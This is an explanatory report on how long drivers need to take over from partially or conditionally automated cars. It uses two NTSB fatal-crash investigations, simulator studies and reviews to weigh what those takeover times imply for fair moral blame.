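# Takeover times and fair blame: can people who supervise automation exercise control within seconds?

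## What is a takeover, and why does its timing matter for blame?

A takeover is a transfer of control from automation to a person. Drivers take over from cars that can steer and hold their speed without help, and pilots take over when an autopilot disconnects. Some takeovers are scheduled, for instance at a motorway exit. Others follow a request from the system, or a failure that leaves the person no choice. Engineers and psychologists have measured how long people need to take over, often in driving simulators. These measurements matter for blame because most philosophers hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it, and exercising control takes time.

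On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E through San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 miles per hour (120 km/h). Ford's hands-free mode, BlueCruise, was controlling the steering and speed. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), which the Ford covered in about 12 seconds. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away, and the Honda's driver died in the collision. These details come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on two such collisions.

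The car had sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, each time because the driver had looked away from the road for at least 5 seconds. In the last 5 seconds, his eyes moved between the windscreen and the centre screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB estimates in one passage that he looked at the road ahead for no more than 0.4 seconds of that time, and in another that he did so for about 1 second. No further alert came, because a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset the alert timer. The cruise control did not slow the car either. Ford had designed it not to brake for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), since at such speeds the sensors too easily mistake a sign or a bridge for a car. Shortly before, another driver had come upon the same Honda and swerved around it.

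Seconds are easier to judge as distances. At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second, so it travels 56 metres in 2 seconds, 139 metres in 5 seconds and 278 metres in 10 seconds. The car needs part of that distance to brake. In a firm emergency stop, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at *v* metres per second stops in *v*²/(2 × 6) metres. From 100 km/h that is 64 metres, which the car would otherwise cover in 2.3 seconds. To stop before an obstacle, the driver must therefore brake at least 2.3 seconds before the car would otherwise hit it. At the Ford's speed in San Antonio the figure is 2.8 seconds, which leaves about 9 of the 12 seconds before the driver had to brake.

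### Level 2 and Level 3

Carmakers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). This scheme is still the most common, but *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between the clarity it offers and what its users understand. Two of the levels matter most for takeovers.

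At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, and the driver does everything else, including watching the road constantly, spotting hazards and noticing when the automation gets something wrong. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep their eyes on the road. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association of carmakers, the driver then has no duty to monitor the road or the system. The driver must still always be available to resume driving.

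A takeover request, usually a chime with a message on the display, signals the driver to resume driving. Level 3 depends on it because a driver who may look away needs to know when to look back. SAE International's early summary, *Automated driving*, required the driver to respond "promptly". The later table of roles, which the legal-services business Simmons Wavelength reproduces in *Level of Driving Automation*, calls for a response in "a timely manner". Neither phrase sets a time limit, and much of the dispute about fair blame is about what that limit should be.

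A silent failure is a failure or limit of the automation that comes with no warning, so the driver has to notice it unaided. The system may have broken down, or it may be working as designed but have misread the scene. The ISO technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) gives the example of a Level 2 car that follows invalid lane markings through roadworks. The San Antonio crash was also a silent failure. The two alerts concerned the driver's gaze and would have sounded even on an empty road, so they did not warn of the car standing in the lane.

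When a request does come, a Level 2 system may switch off immediately, while a Level 3 system keeps driving for a time and may bring the car to a safe stop if the driver does not respond, according to the second part of the same ISO report. A Level 3 driver may therefore have more help in the seconds after the request, despite starting with a much poorer grasp of the scene.

SAE International defines its levels by the role that the design expects of each party. In its Level 1 example, adaptive cruise control manages only the speed, and a driver who fails to watch the road is still the driver, even while neglecting the role. The same reasoning applies at Level 2, where the driver also has to keep watching. The levels therefore establish who should act when something goes wrong, but no system of levels could establish by definition whether a person in that role can act within the seconds available.

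### From cue to outcome

A person has to complete several steps between the first sign of trouble and a safe outcome. The first sign is a cue, such as a chime, brake lights or a car ahead that suddenly changes lanes. The person has to notice the cue, stop doing anything else and look at the road. Looking at the road is not enough to prevent a crash. In the second crash that the NTSB investigated, in Philadelphia eight days after the first, the monitoring camera recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen for all of the last 5 seconds before impact. She had also been drinking, and she was probably holding a phone in her line of sight. Her car hit two stopped vehicles without any attempt to brake.

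After looking, a driver needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding it and anticipating what happens next. For the driver in San Antonio this would have meant seeing a car, grasping that it was standing still and realising that the Ford would reach it within seconds. It is hard to tell that a car is standing still at a distance, at night and in thin traffic, because it looks much like one moving ahead. The main clue is that its image grows, which psychologists call looming, and drivers on an open motorway are not expecting it.

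The driver must then decide what to do. Braking is simple but needs distance. Steering into the next lane may still work when it is too late to brake, but the driver has to know whether that lane is free, because a swerve could cause another collision. The driver's hands and feet then carry out the decision, and the tyres and brakes need time to change the car's speed or direction. Even after resuming control, the driver may steer less steadily than usual for a while. ISO has a separate term, control stabilisation time, for the period until normal driving returns.

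The steps do not always come in this order. A startled person may grab the wheel before taking in the scene, and may understand the danger only while braking. Researchers can time a hand movement to a fraction of a second, but they have to infer when the person understood the situation. This makes blame harder to judge, because the step that is easiest to time is also the weakest evidence of whether the person acted for a reason.

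### Takeover time, time budget and available time

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request, or from the onset of a silent failure, to the person's first deliberate control input. Studies differ on the end point. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes two definitions. In the first, takeover time ends at the first physical sign of readiness, such as a hand on the wheel. In the second, which the review adopts, it ends when the driver begins to control the car consciously. Researchers usually take this to be when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent of its travel. The second definition suits this report better because a hand can reach the wheel by reflex, but it is still only a proxy, since these movements do not show what the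 driver understood.

The choice of starting point is also a problem. For silent failures, ISO defines a "decision time" that begins when the driver detects the failure. This measure excludes the time before detection, which in San Antonio was the entire interval. Measuring from the onset of the failure includes that time.

Available time runs from the first cue the person could notice to the moment of harm, assuming the car carries on as before. When that first cue is a takeover request, the available time is called the time budget. Engineers usually end the time budget at the limit of what the system can handle, which is also the point of impact when that limit is an obstacle in the lane. Unlike takeover time, which describes what the person did, available time describes the situation they were in. Liang and colleagues call the time budget minus the takeover time the takeover buffer, and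 the braking or steering has to take effect within it.

The timeline below uses invented figures for a car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stopped lorry, in one case with a takeover request and in the other without any warning.

| Seconds left at a steady 100 km/h | With a takeover request | With a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (194 m) | The request sounds; the time budget starts | The car in front hides the lorry |
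| 5.0 (139 m) | The driver is looking at the road | The car in front swerves away; the available time starts |
| 4.0 (111 m) | The driver brakes: takeover time 3.0 s | The driver is looking at a screen |
| 2.3 (64 m) | The car is already slowing | Last moment at which braking can prevent the crash |
| 1.5 (42 m) | The car is already slowing | The driver brakes: takeover time 3.5 s |
| Outcome | The car stops 47 m short of the lorry | The car hits the lorry at about 59 km/h |

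The two takeover times differ by only half a second. The outcomes differ mostly because one driver had 7 seconds available and the other had 5. The second driver was 0.8 seconds too late to avoid the crash, but braking still cut the impact speed by about 40 km/h, which could decide whether anyone in the car survives. A judgment about blame therefore has to distinguish a late response from no response.

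The available time is less fixed than it looks on the timeline, because it depends on what counts as a noticeable cue and on the driver's earlier choices. The Honda was visible for 12 seconds, but it was recognisably stationary for somewhat less time, and that shorter time is the useful figure. In Philadelphia the car was travelling at 71 mph (114 km/h), and the stopped vehicles were in the line of sight for about 5 seconds. At the posted limit of 45 mph, they would have been in the line of sight for 7.9 seconds. After subtracting the distance needed for a firm stop, the driver had 2.4 seconds to get to the brake, compared with 6.3 seconds at the limit. A car ahead may have blocked the view for part of that time, which would make both braking times shorter. If the driver objects that 2.4 seconds was too little, one reply is that the driver chose the speed.

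### Blame, liability and the question of too little time

On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people are usually morally responsible for what happened only if they had control over it and knew, or were in a position to know, what was at stake. Many philosophers identify this control with reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting and to act on them. Others emphasise fair opportunity, which requires that a person's capacities and circumstances gave them a reasonable chance of avoiding the wrong. Seconds matter on either account because a person has to notice a reason before acting on it.

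The San Antonio crash also raises a question about the knowledge requirement. The NTSB judged that the driver understood how BlueCruise worked and what its limits were, and the owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times. But the manual did not specifically mention that, above 65 mph, the cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle. The driver could have known that he had to watch the road, but it is much less clear that he could have known how completely the outcome depended on his doing so.

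Blame here means the moral judgment that a person is at fault. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can exist without moral fault. German law, for example, generally makes the keeper of a car pay for injuries the car causes, however careful the keeper was. A driver can also be blameworthy without owing damages, for example by reading messages for a mile and hitting nothing. So a rule about who pays after a failed takeover may be a sensible way to compensate victims without being a guide to who was at fault.

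The NTSB determines the causes of crashes and does not assign fault or liability. In San Antonio, it named the driver's failure to respond, through distraction and overreliance on the automation, as the probable cause, and listed the system's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the driver had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and begin to evade it. That conclusion comes close to the moral question, because it means his failure to respond was not due to a lack of time.

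In other crashes, the chain from cue to outcome would take any ordinary person in that seat longer than the time available, so nothing the driver could do after the cue would have prevented the harm. The driver can then hardly be blamed for braking too late, but may be fairly blamed for something earlier, such as the speed or the minutes spent looking at a screen, when there was ample time to choose otherwise. At Level 2 there is often an earlier fault of this kind. At Level 3 there may be none, because the design allowed the driver to look away.

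## How quickly do drivers act after a takeover request?

In most experiments, drivers make their first deliberate input between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds after a takeover request. The average is below 1 second under some conditions and close to 20 under others, and one driver in an unhurried test took more than 25. The times depend partly on what the drivers were doing and how they received the request, but one of the strongest influences is how much time they had. Judging whether a driver had a fair chance to act therefore requires understanding what these times measure.

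### The average of 2.72 seconds

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, and later reviews still start from its figures. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Near the bottom of the range, drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign did so after 0.87 seconds. At the top, drivers who were shown a 60-second countdown took over after about 20 seconds. Individual drivers' times must have varied even more, because each of the 520 figures is an average.

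Most of the figures are for requested takeovers at Level 3 or above. Only 62 of the 520 come from Level 2, and only 34 from conditions without a request. Five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and nearly all the others used a simulator.

Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in the hand, and averaged the differences across experiments. These comparisons can show cause and effect because the rest of the experiment stays the same, but each rests on only 4 to 17 studies. They then correlated 18 features of the experiments with all the average takeover times. This uses far more data, but some features tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, a takeover request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster when the same experiment included conditions with and without one. Across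 all experiments, however, the average takeover time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), probably because experiments with a request more often gave drivers another task and a longer time budget.

The third method was a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some experiments producing longer times than others across the board. Leaving out the error terms and the terms for missing data, the model for the mean takeover time *T* in seconds is:

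ln *T* = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3 or above) − 0.213 (sound) − 0.180 (vibration) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld device) − 0.466 (high urgency) − 0.219 (medium urgency) + 0.182 (other traffic)

Each term is included only if its feature is present. High urgency means that a collision is at most 8 seconds away, or that the experimenters told drivers to react as fast as they could. For a Level 3 driver who is watching a fixed screen when an urgent request sounds, with no other traffic to consider, the sum is 1.062 + 0.285 − 0.213 + 0.098 − 0.466 = 0.766. The predicted takeover time is *e* to the power of 0.766, or 2.15 seconds. A Level 2 driver in the same situation would take 1.62 seconds. Because the model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, each feature multiplies the time itself. Holding a device multiplies it by 1.26, which would bring the Level 3 driver to 2.71 seconds.

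### What makes drivers faster or slower

The table compares the differences that Zhang and colleagues found within experiments with those their model predicts for the driver in the example.

| Change | Within experiments | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available (in the model, low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
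| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibration (in the model, added to sound) | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |
| Other traffic to take into account | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not modelled |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | not modelled |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s | not modelled |

The least certain entries are the within-experiment figures for sound, vibration, traffic, anticipation and closed eyes. Each comes from five or fewer studies, and the significance test that Zhang and colleagues used cannot give a significant result with fewer than six.

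Handheld devices seem to delay takeovers largely because drivers have to move their arms back to the driving position. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all where takeovers can be urgent.

A visual signal alone is a poor takeover request because a driver who is reading may not see it. In a San José State University simulator study, *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, every driver received a sound and a visual warning, and half reported not seeing the visual one.

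Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time, even though some of the experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Other influences, such as traffic, can matter more. In one experiment in the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues, both young and old drivers took 2.4 to 2.8 seconds on a nearly empty road and 3.3 to 3.7 seconds in denser traffic. But in another, where the drivers were reading and nothing was urgent, the older group took 4.33 seconds and the younger group 3.61. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks.

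The review lists 23 influences on takeover time, including fatigue and trust in the automation. Many occur together, so it is hard to say how much any one contributed to a particular driver's delay.

### Why the figures differ between studies

Not all researchers use the usual steering and braking thresholds for the first input. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) found one experiment that counted braking from 2 per cent of maximum pressure. Other researchers accept any input. Zhang and colleagues included experiments in which drivers took over by pressing a button. A light touch on the pedal may therefore end the takeover time in one experiment but not in another.

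A driver's first input may also be wrong. In the San José study, more than three-quarters of the drivers accelerated and steered instead of braking after they took over. A third of those drivers later believed they had braked.

Takeover times also have a long tail. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a few take much longer, which pulls the mean above the median. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both. The slow drivers matter most for safety, but the averages leave out drivers who never responded, because they have no takeover time, so the published means are too low. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to determine what time budget is safe. Times varied more in groups with longer averages, so a rule based on the average driver fails most often in the conditions where drivers are slowest.

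Participants also know they are in an experiment. Almost all the studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed began with a practice drive, and in 92 of Zhang's 129, the same people went through more than one condition. Practice and anticipation both make drivers faster, as the table shows. On a real motorway, a request may come after an uneventful hour. In one experiment that Soares and colleagues reviewed, drivers reacted later and swerved more sharply the longer the automation had been driving. The published averages are therefore probably too short for a first request on an ordinary journey.

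Simulators may distort the times in the other direction, because nobody can get hurt in one and drivers may feel less need to hurry. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple simulators than in more realistic ones, but studies using the simple simulators tended to have easier scenarios and no second task. When Zhang and colleagues controlled for other features of the experiments, the realism of the simulator made no significant difference.

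Takeover times from public roads look much shorter. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, in *“Human” Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), examined what happened when the automation disengaged during tests in California between 2014 and 2017. Across 1,143 takeovers, four manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. They take the difference from Zhang's 2.72 seconds as a sign that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results.

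But the drivers were different too. Those in California were trained test drivers whose job was to watch the automation and step in, so they were more like attentive Level 2 drivers than like someone reading at Level 3. The figures also came from the manufacturers, whose early annual reports to the state had to include the time a driver took to resume control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Favarò, in *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements*, describes the data as fragmented and points to several shortcomings in the regulations. The mean of 1.14 seconds shows what prepared professionals can do, and it would be unfair to hold an ordinary driver to it.

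Experiments with real cars and ordinary drivers are rarer. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, put 17 Volvo employees in a car on a test track. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car to imitate Level 3 automation, while the participants played a game on a tablet fixed to the dashboard. The takeover request combined a tone, a message and a tug of the seat belt, and came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone of a simulated roadworks zone. A car ahead hid the cones for the first 5 to 7 of those seconds. All the drivers resumed control well before the roadworks, and nobody crashed. They began to steer at least as early as in manual driving, although they drove slightly faster and accelerated harder.

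This is a better result than many simulator experiments have produced. The task was also easier, because the car travelled at no more than about 70 km/h and the drivers had several seconds at the controls before they could see the cones. Pipkorn and colleagues say they cannot tell whether realism or timing explains the difference. They also point out that a long takeover time need not lead to bad driving if the driver then responds quickly and well.

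Simulators seem to be more reliable for comparisons than for exact times. Eriksson's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, compared takeovers in a simulator with takeovers on the road and found relative validity, meaning that effects point the same way in both settings. It is therefore safe to say that holding a phone delays a takeover, but much less safe to assume that the delay on a real road would be exactly 1.33 seconds.

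### Drivers take longer when they have longer

Most experiments place an obstacle in the road, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied takeovers without one, as when a driver plans to leave a motorway. In a simulator, the automation drove at 70 mph (113 km/h) while a voice repeatedly asked 26 drivers to resume control. The experimenters told them to do so only when they felt safe. The thesis gives a median of 4.57 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the system and 6.06 seconds for those who had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from 1.98 to 25.75 seconds, and the slowest driver had not been reading.

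In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), a press statement about the study, Stanton urged designers to plan for the full range of response times instead of the mean. Eriksson added that a warning of 7 seconds, a figure from research on emergencies, could cause drivers to swerve or brake harshly when neither is needed. When judging blame, though, the long times may overstate how long drivers needed. A driver who took 25 seconds with an empty road ahead may not have needed that long, because drivers were told to wait until they felt safe and faced no penalty for delay.

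The same pattern appears when experimenters vary the time budget. The review by Liang and colleagues includes experiments led by Gold (2013), Clark (2017), Dogan (2021), Huang (2022), Shahini (2023) and Wu (2024). The table gives the mean takeover time at the shortest and longest time budgets in each experiment.

| Experiment | Shortest time budget | Takeover time | Longest time budget | Takeover time |
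|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 s | 2.10 s | 7 s | 2.89 s |
| Clark | 4.5 s | 2.07 s | 7.5 s | 1.91 s |
| Dogan | 4 s | 2.28 s | 8 s | 2.80 s |
| Huang | 4 s | 1.75 s | 7 s | 1.79 s |
| Shahini | 5 s | 2.05 s | 10 s | 2.60 s |
| Wu | 3 s | 2.07 s | 15 s | 3.08 s |

Takeover time rose with the time budget in five of the six experiments, though it hardly changed in Huang's. It rose far less than the budget did. When Wu's drivers had 15 seconds instead of 3, they took only 1.5 times as long to make their first input. That left them about 12 seconds for the manoeuvre with the longer budget and less than 1 second with the shorter one. A firm stop from 60 km/h, the speed in this experiment, has to begin 1.4 seconds before impact. If there had been a stationary obstacle at the end of the 3 seconds, the average driver would have acted fast but still braked too late to stop.

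Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern using a distinction from earlier research on braking, between the ability to act quickly and the motivation to do so. A driver who has time will use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, but will skip these steps when there is less time.

Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact. If a collision comes 3 seconds after the request, no driver can record a takeover time of 4 seconds. The slowest drivers crash without responding and are left out of the average. Their exclusion lowers the mean takeover time under a short time budget, in addition to the effect of some drivers hurrying.

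Drivers cannot always respond fast enough, either. In one experiment that Eriksson reviews, drivers had only 2 seconds' warning for emergency requests and took 4.3 seconds on average, more than twice the time they had. When the same drivers had 30 seconds, they averaged 8.7 seconds on one occasion and 6.8 on another. The 6.8-second average came after the emergency request, which may have taught them to expect trouble.

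Drivers who take over quickly often do so less safely. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which short time budgets or heavy mental workload led drivers to respond fast but brake or steer dangerously hard. Only 8 of the 36 simulator studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported how many drivers crashed, and the rates ranged from zero to 60 per cent. In one of them, the probability of a crash settled near zero once drivers had more than 10 seconds to take over.

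A measured takeover time therefore partly reflects how much time the driver had, and is not a fixed human limit. A driver who acted after 3 seconds with 7 available might have acted in 2 if the danger had been closer. A driver who acted after 2 seconds with 4 available may have jerked the wheel before seeing what was in the next lane. Treating 2.72 seconds as the time that people need would wrongly blame a driver who used a fourth second to check for a motorcycle, and excuse one who could have braked sooner but did not bother.

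### How much time should a request allow?

Liang and colleagues argue that requesting a takeover earlier improves the outcome only up to a point. They describe the relation between time budget and outcome as an inverted U. When the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, the outcome is poor and may be a collision. As the budget grows beyond the takeover time, the outcome improves, peaks and then slowly declines, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm or find it tiresome.

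The curve is a sketch that Liang and colleagues drew from the literature, and nobody has yet fitted it to data. Its vertical axis combines safety with comfort. They expect safety to stay high past the peak, so the decline there is mostly in comfort and efficiency. The rising side therefore matters much more for judging blame, because a driver who gets a request annoyingly early still has a chance to avoid the harm.

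It is uncertain how much time drivers should be given to take over. The time budgets recommended in the review's experiments range from 5 to 15 seconds. Many researchers use 7 seconds, although drivers still have low situation awareness by then. In one experiment, 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the recommended budgets and found an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

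*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), by the same team, looks for a way to fit the time budget to the driver. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h. Every request came 7 seconds before a crash site that blocked the lane. The experimenters varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did beforehand. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. The best results came with takeover buffers of 5 to 6 seconds, with little difference between those two lengths.

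This does not show that 6 seconds is enough for everyone. The time budget was always 7 seconds, so drivers had a 6-second buffer only if they responded within about 1 second. These quick drivers may have done well because they were more skilled or faced an easier scene. The experiment also could not show whether a buffer of 8 or 10 seconds would have been better still, because no driver could have had one. Most of the drivers would have liked more than 7 seconds.

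Liang and colleagues used these preferences to derive a rule for adaptive time budgets. The system predicts the driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one with a predicted time of 5 seconds would get 10.3. Oddly, the budget drops as the prediction passes 3 seconds, from 9.25 seconds for a prediction of 2.9 to 8.4 for a prediction of 3.1. The rule matched what the drivers said they wanted better than a fixed 7 seconds did, with an average error 13 per cent smaller, but none of them had driven with it. Liang and colleagues also limit the rule to situations that the system can foresee. If another car suddenly cuts in, the system may have no extra time to give the driver.

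An adaptive time budget could change arguments about fault. Liang and colleagues note in their review that every time budget assumes something about what the driver can do, and that one that is too short may be a failure of the system instead of the driver. With an adaptive budget, the car could store that assumption as a number, the predicted takeover time. If the request left less time than predicted, the driver would have good evidence that they never had a fair opportunity. If it left much more, the driver would find it harder to argue that there was too little time, unless the prediction was wrong for that driver on that day.

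## How long does it take to understand the situation again?

Most drivers act within a few seconds of a takeover request, but they need longer to understand what is happening around the car. Estimates range from about 3 seconds to more than 20, depending on what researchers count as understanding. During this time drivers are steering with only a partial understanding of the road, so holding the wheel is poor evidence that they know how to respond.

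In an experiment for the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), many drivers took over without stopping what they were doing. The researchers analysed 87 people in simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. While the car drove itself, these drivers watched a film on a mounted phone, played Tetris, read a magazine, solved puzzles, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn. The researchers told them to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe, and they did so after 3 to 5 seconds on average. Some people at both sites drove with the film still running. At UCL, only 15.5 per cent fully disengaged from the film and 12.1 per cent from Tetris, compared with 43.5 and 82.6 per cent at Loughborough. The rates differ so much that neither set is a reliable guide to drivers in general.

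A short takeover time can be a bad sign, because a driver can take over faster by not putting the phone away first. Drivers looked at the rear-view mirror for an average of only a quarter of a second between the takeover request and the end of 30 seconds of manual driving. But both scenarios required only a change of speed, so these drivers needed the mirror less than a driver who has to steer around an obstacle.

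### How researchers measure awareness

Nobody can observe situation awareness directly. The best-known way to measure it is to freeze a driving simulation without notice, blank the screens and ask drivers what was around the car and what was about to happen. Critics object that this method captures only single moments and depends on memory. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, reply that people who score well on these questions also tend to perform better at the task itself.

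In a variant, people reconstruct the scene by placing cars on a map of the road. Researchers can then measure mistakes in metres instead of marking answers right or wrong. But people may forget where one car was while placing the others, so the method can miss things they knew a moment earlier.

Researchers can record eye movements without interrupting the drive, but the recordings show what a driver has missed more reliably than what the driver has understood. A driver who has played Tetris for several minutes and has not yet looked in the mirror is unlikely to know what is behind the car. A driver who has looked may still not have taken it in, much as the driver in Philadelphia faced the road without braking.

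Some experimenters also test whether drivers look towards a latent hazard, a place where a danger could appear, such as a parked lorry that might hide a pedestrian. A driver who checks that spot in advance has probably understood why it matters, so hazard detection comes closer than the other methods to measuring anticipation, the part of situation awareness that does most to prevent crashes.

Driving behaviour is harder to interpret. The Department for Transport study timed how long drivers took to slow down after a speed-limit sign at roadworks, on the assumption that drivers who understood the scene would slow down. The averages were 14 to 19 seconds at UCL and 3 to 5 seconds at Loughborough, and the gap was just as wide among drivers who had been doing nothing beforehand. A gap that large probably comes more from differences between the two simulators than from what the drivers understood.

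In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people who felt they had too little time did not perform measurably worse than the rest. A driver's later claim to have felt ready or rushed is therefore weak evidence of what that driver knew.

### What drivers know after 3, 7 and 20 seconds

Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat of a car travelling at about 100 km/h. Each video lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each video, the participants placed the other cars on a map and marked each one as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own. Each participant watched 24 videos. A different group watched a second version of each video that ended at the same moment but started earlier or later, so the researchers could compare reconstructions of the same scene after different viewing times.

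Participants needed more time to judge some things than others. They got better at placing cars in the correct lane as video length increased from 1 to 3 seconds, but not after that. Their count of the cars was about as accurate after 7 seconds as after 20. Their errors in distance stopped shrinking at around 12 seconds. Their speed judgements were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, and were better with the longer version of a video in 23 of the 24 pairs.

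The order makes sense because a person has to find a car before tracking how it moves. The participants' eye movements fit this explanation. In the first few seconds they divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, and later they looked at the mirrors less often.

However, the 20-second figure comes from a demanding test. The other cars were at most 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h) faster or slower than the participant's, and some differed by only half as much. At the smaller difference, the gap between two cars changes by less than 9 metres in 7 seconds, whereas a stationary lorry would come 28 metres closer every second. People who need 20 seconds to tell that a car in the next lane is slowly falling behind may need far less to see that they are about to hit something.

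In other respects the experiment was too easy. The participants were young people at an engineering university, they knew that they would have to reconstruct the scene, and they had no phone or game to put down first. None of the cars braked or changed lanes. Lu and colleagues accept that real drivers may need longer, and decline to recommend a single warning time because the time drivers need depends so much on the traffic.

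### Finding hidden hazards

Recognising a latent hazard also takes several seconds. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues told drivers in a simulator not to look at the road while they did a task inside the car for more than a minute. The drivers then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. A comparison group that drove manually throughout detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than the drivers who had only 4 seconds.

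Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to match the manual group. This estimate is coarse, since the experiment did not test 7 seconds or anything between 8 and 12, and it applies to younger drivers. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, repeated the test with middle-aged drivers, who anticipated more of the hazards and regained their awareness sooner. Their additional years of driving had probably taught them where to look. A warning that gives one driver a fair chance of spotting a hidden pedestrian may therefore be too short for another, even if both reach for the wheel at the same moment.

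### The gap between the first action and the first mirror check

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the whole takeover sequence in a simulator with 60 drivers aged 20 to 76. One group drove manually, one monitored the automation, one read on a tablet and one played Tetris on a tablet. The automation drove at 120 km/h and, after requesting a takeover, kept driving until the driver switched it off. If the driver didn't respond within 10 seconds, it stopped the car.

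Ninety per cent of the drivers who had been playing Tetris had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds. The same share had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8 seconds. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 per cent to have looked in a mirror and at the speedometer. Some of them probably drove for several seconds without knowing what was behind them, and a car at 120 km/h covers 167 metres in 5 seconds.

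These figures describe the slower drivers, so they cannot be compared with an average takeover time. Automation also did not cause the whole delay, since drivers who had been in manual control all along also took a while to check their mirrors after the same warning. The distracted drivers were at most 5 seconds slower than the manual drivers.

The drivers in the Tetris group may not have been in a hurry, either, because their car would keep itself safe for a while. In Gold's 2013 experiment, drivers were 5 or 7 seconds from a collision and had an urgent reason to change lanes. They looked in a mirror after about 3 seconds on average, according to Lu and colleagues. Like takeover time, the time to the first mirror check seems to depend partly on how much time drivers have.

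In *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2018) also measured when drivers first glanced at the side mirrors and speedometer. Drivers did so later after distracted automated driving than after manual driving. Because the teams overlap and the tasks are so similar, the two publications may well describe the same drivers, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

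### Steering settles last

The longest estimate comes from Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a moving simulator on a motorway with gentle curves. The automation switched off after 6 minutes in one drive, and whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds in another. The researchers then tracked the drivers' gaze and steering for a minute.

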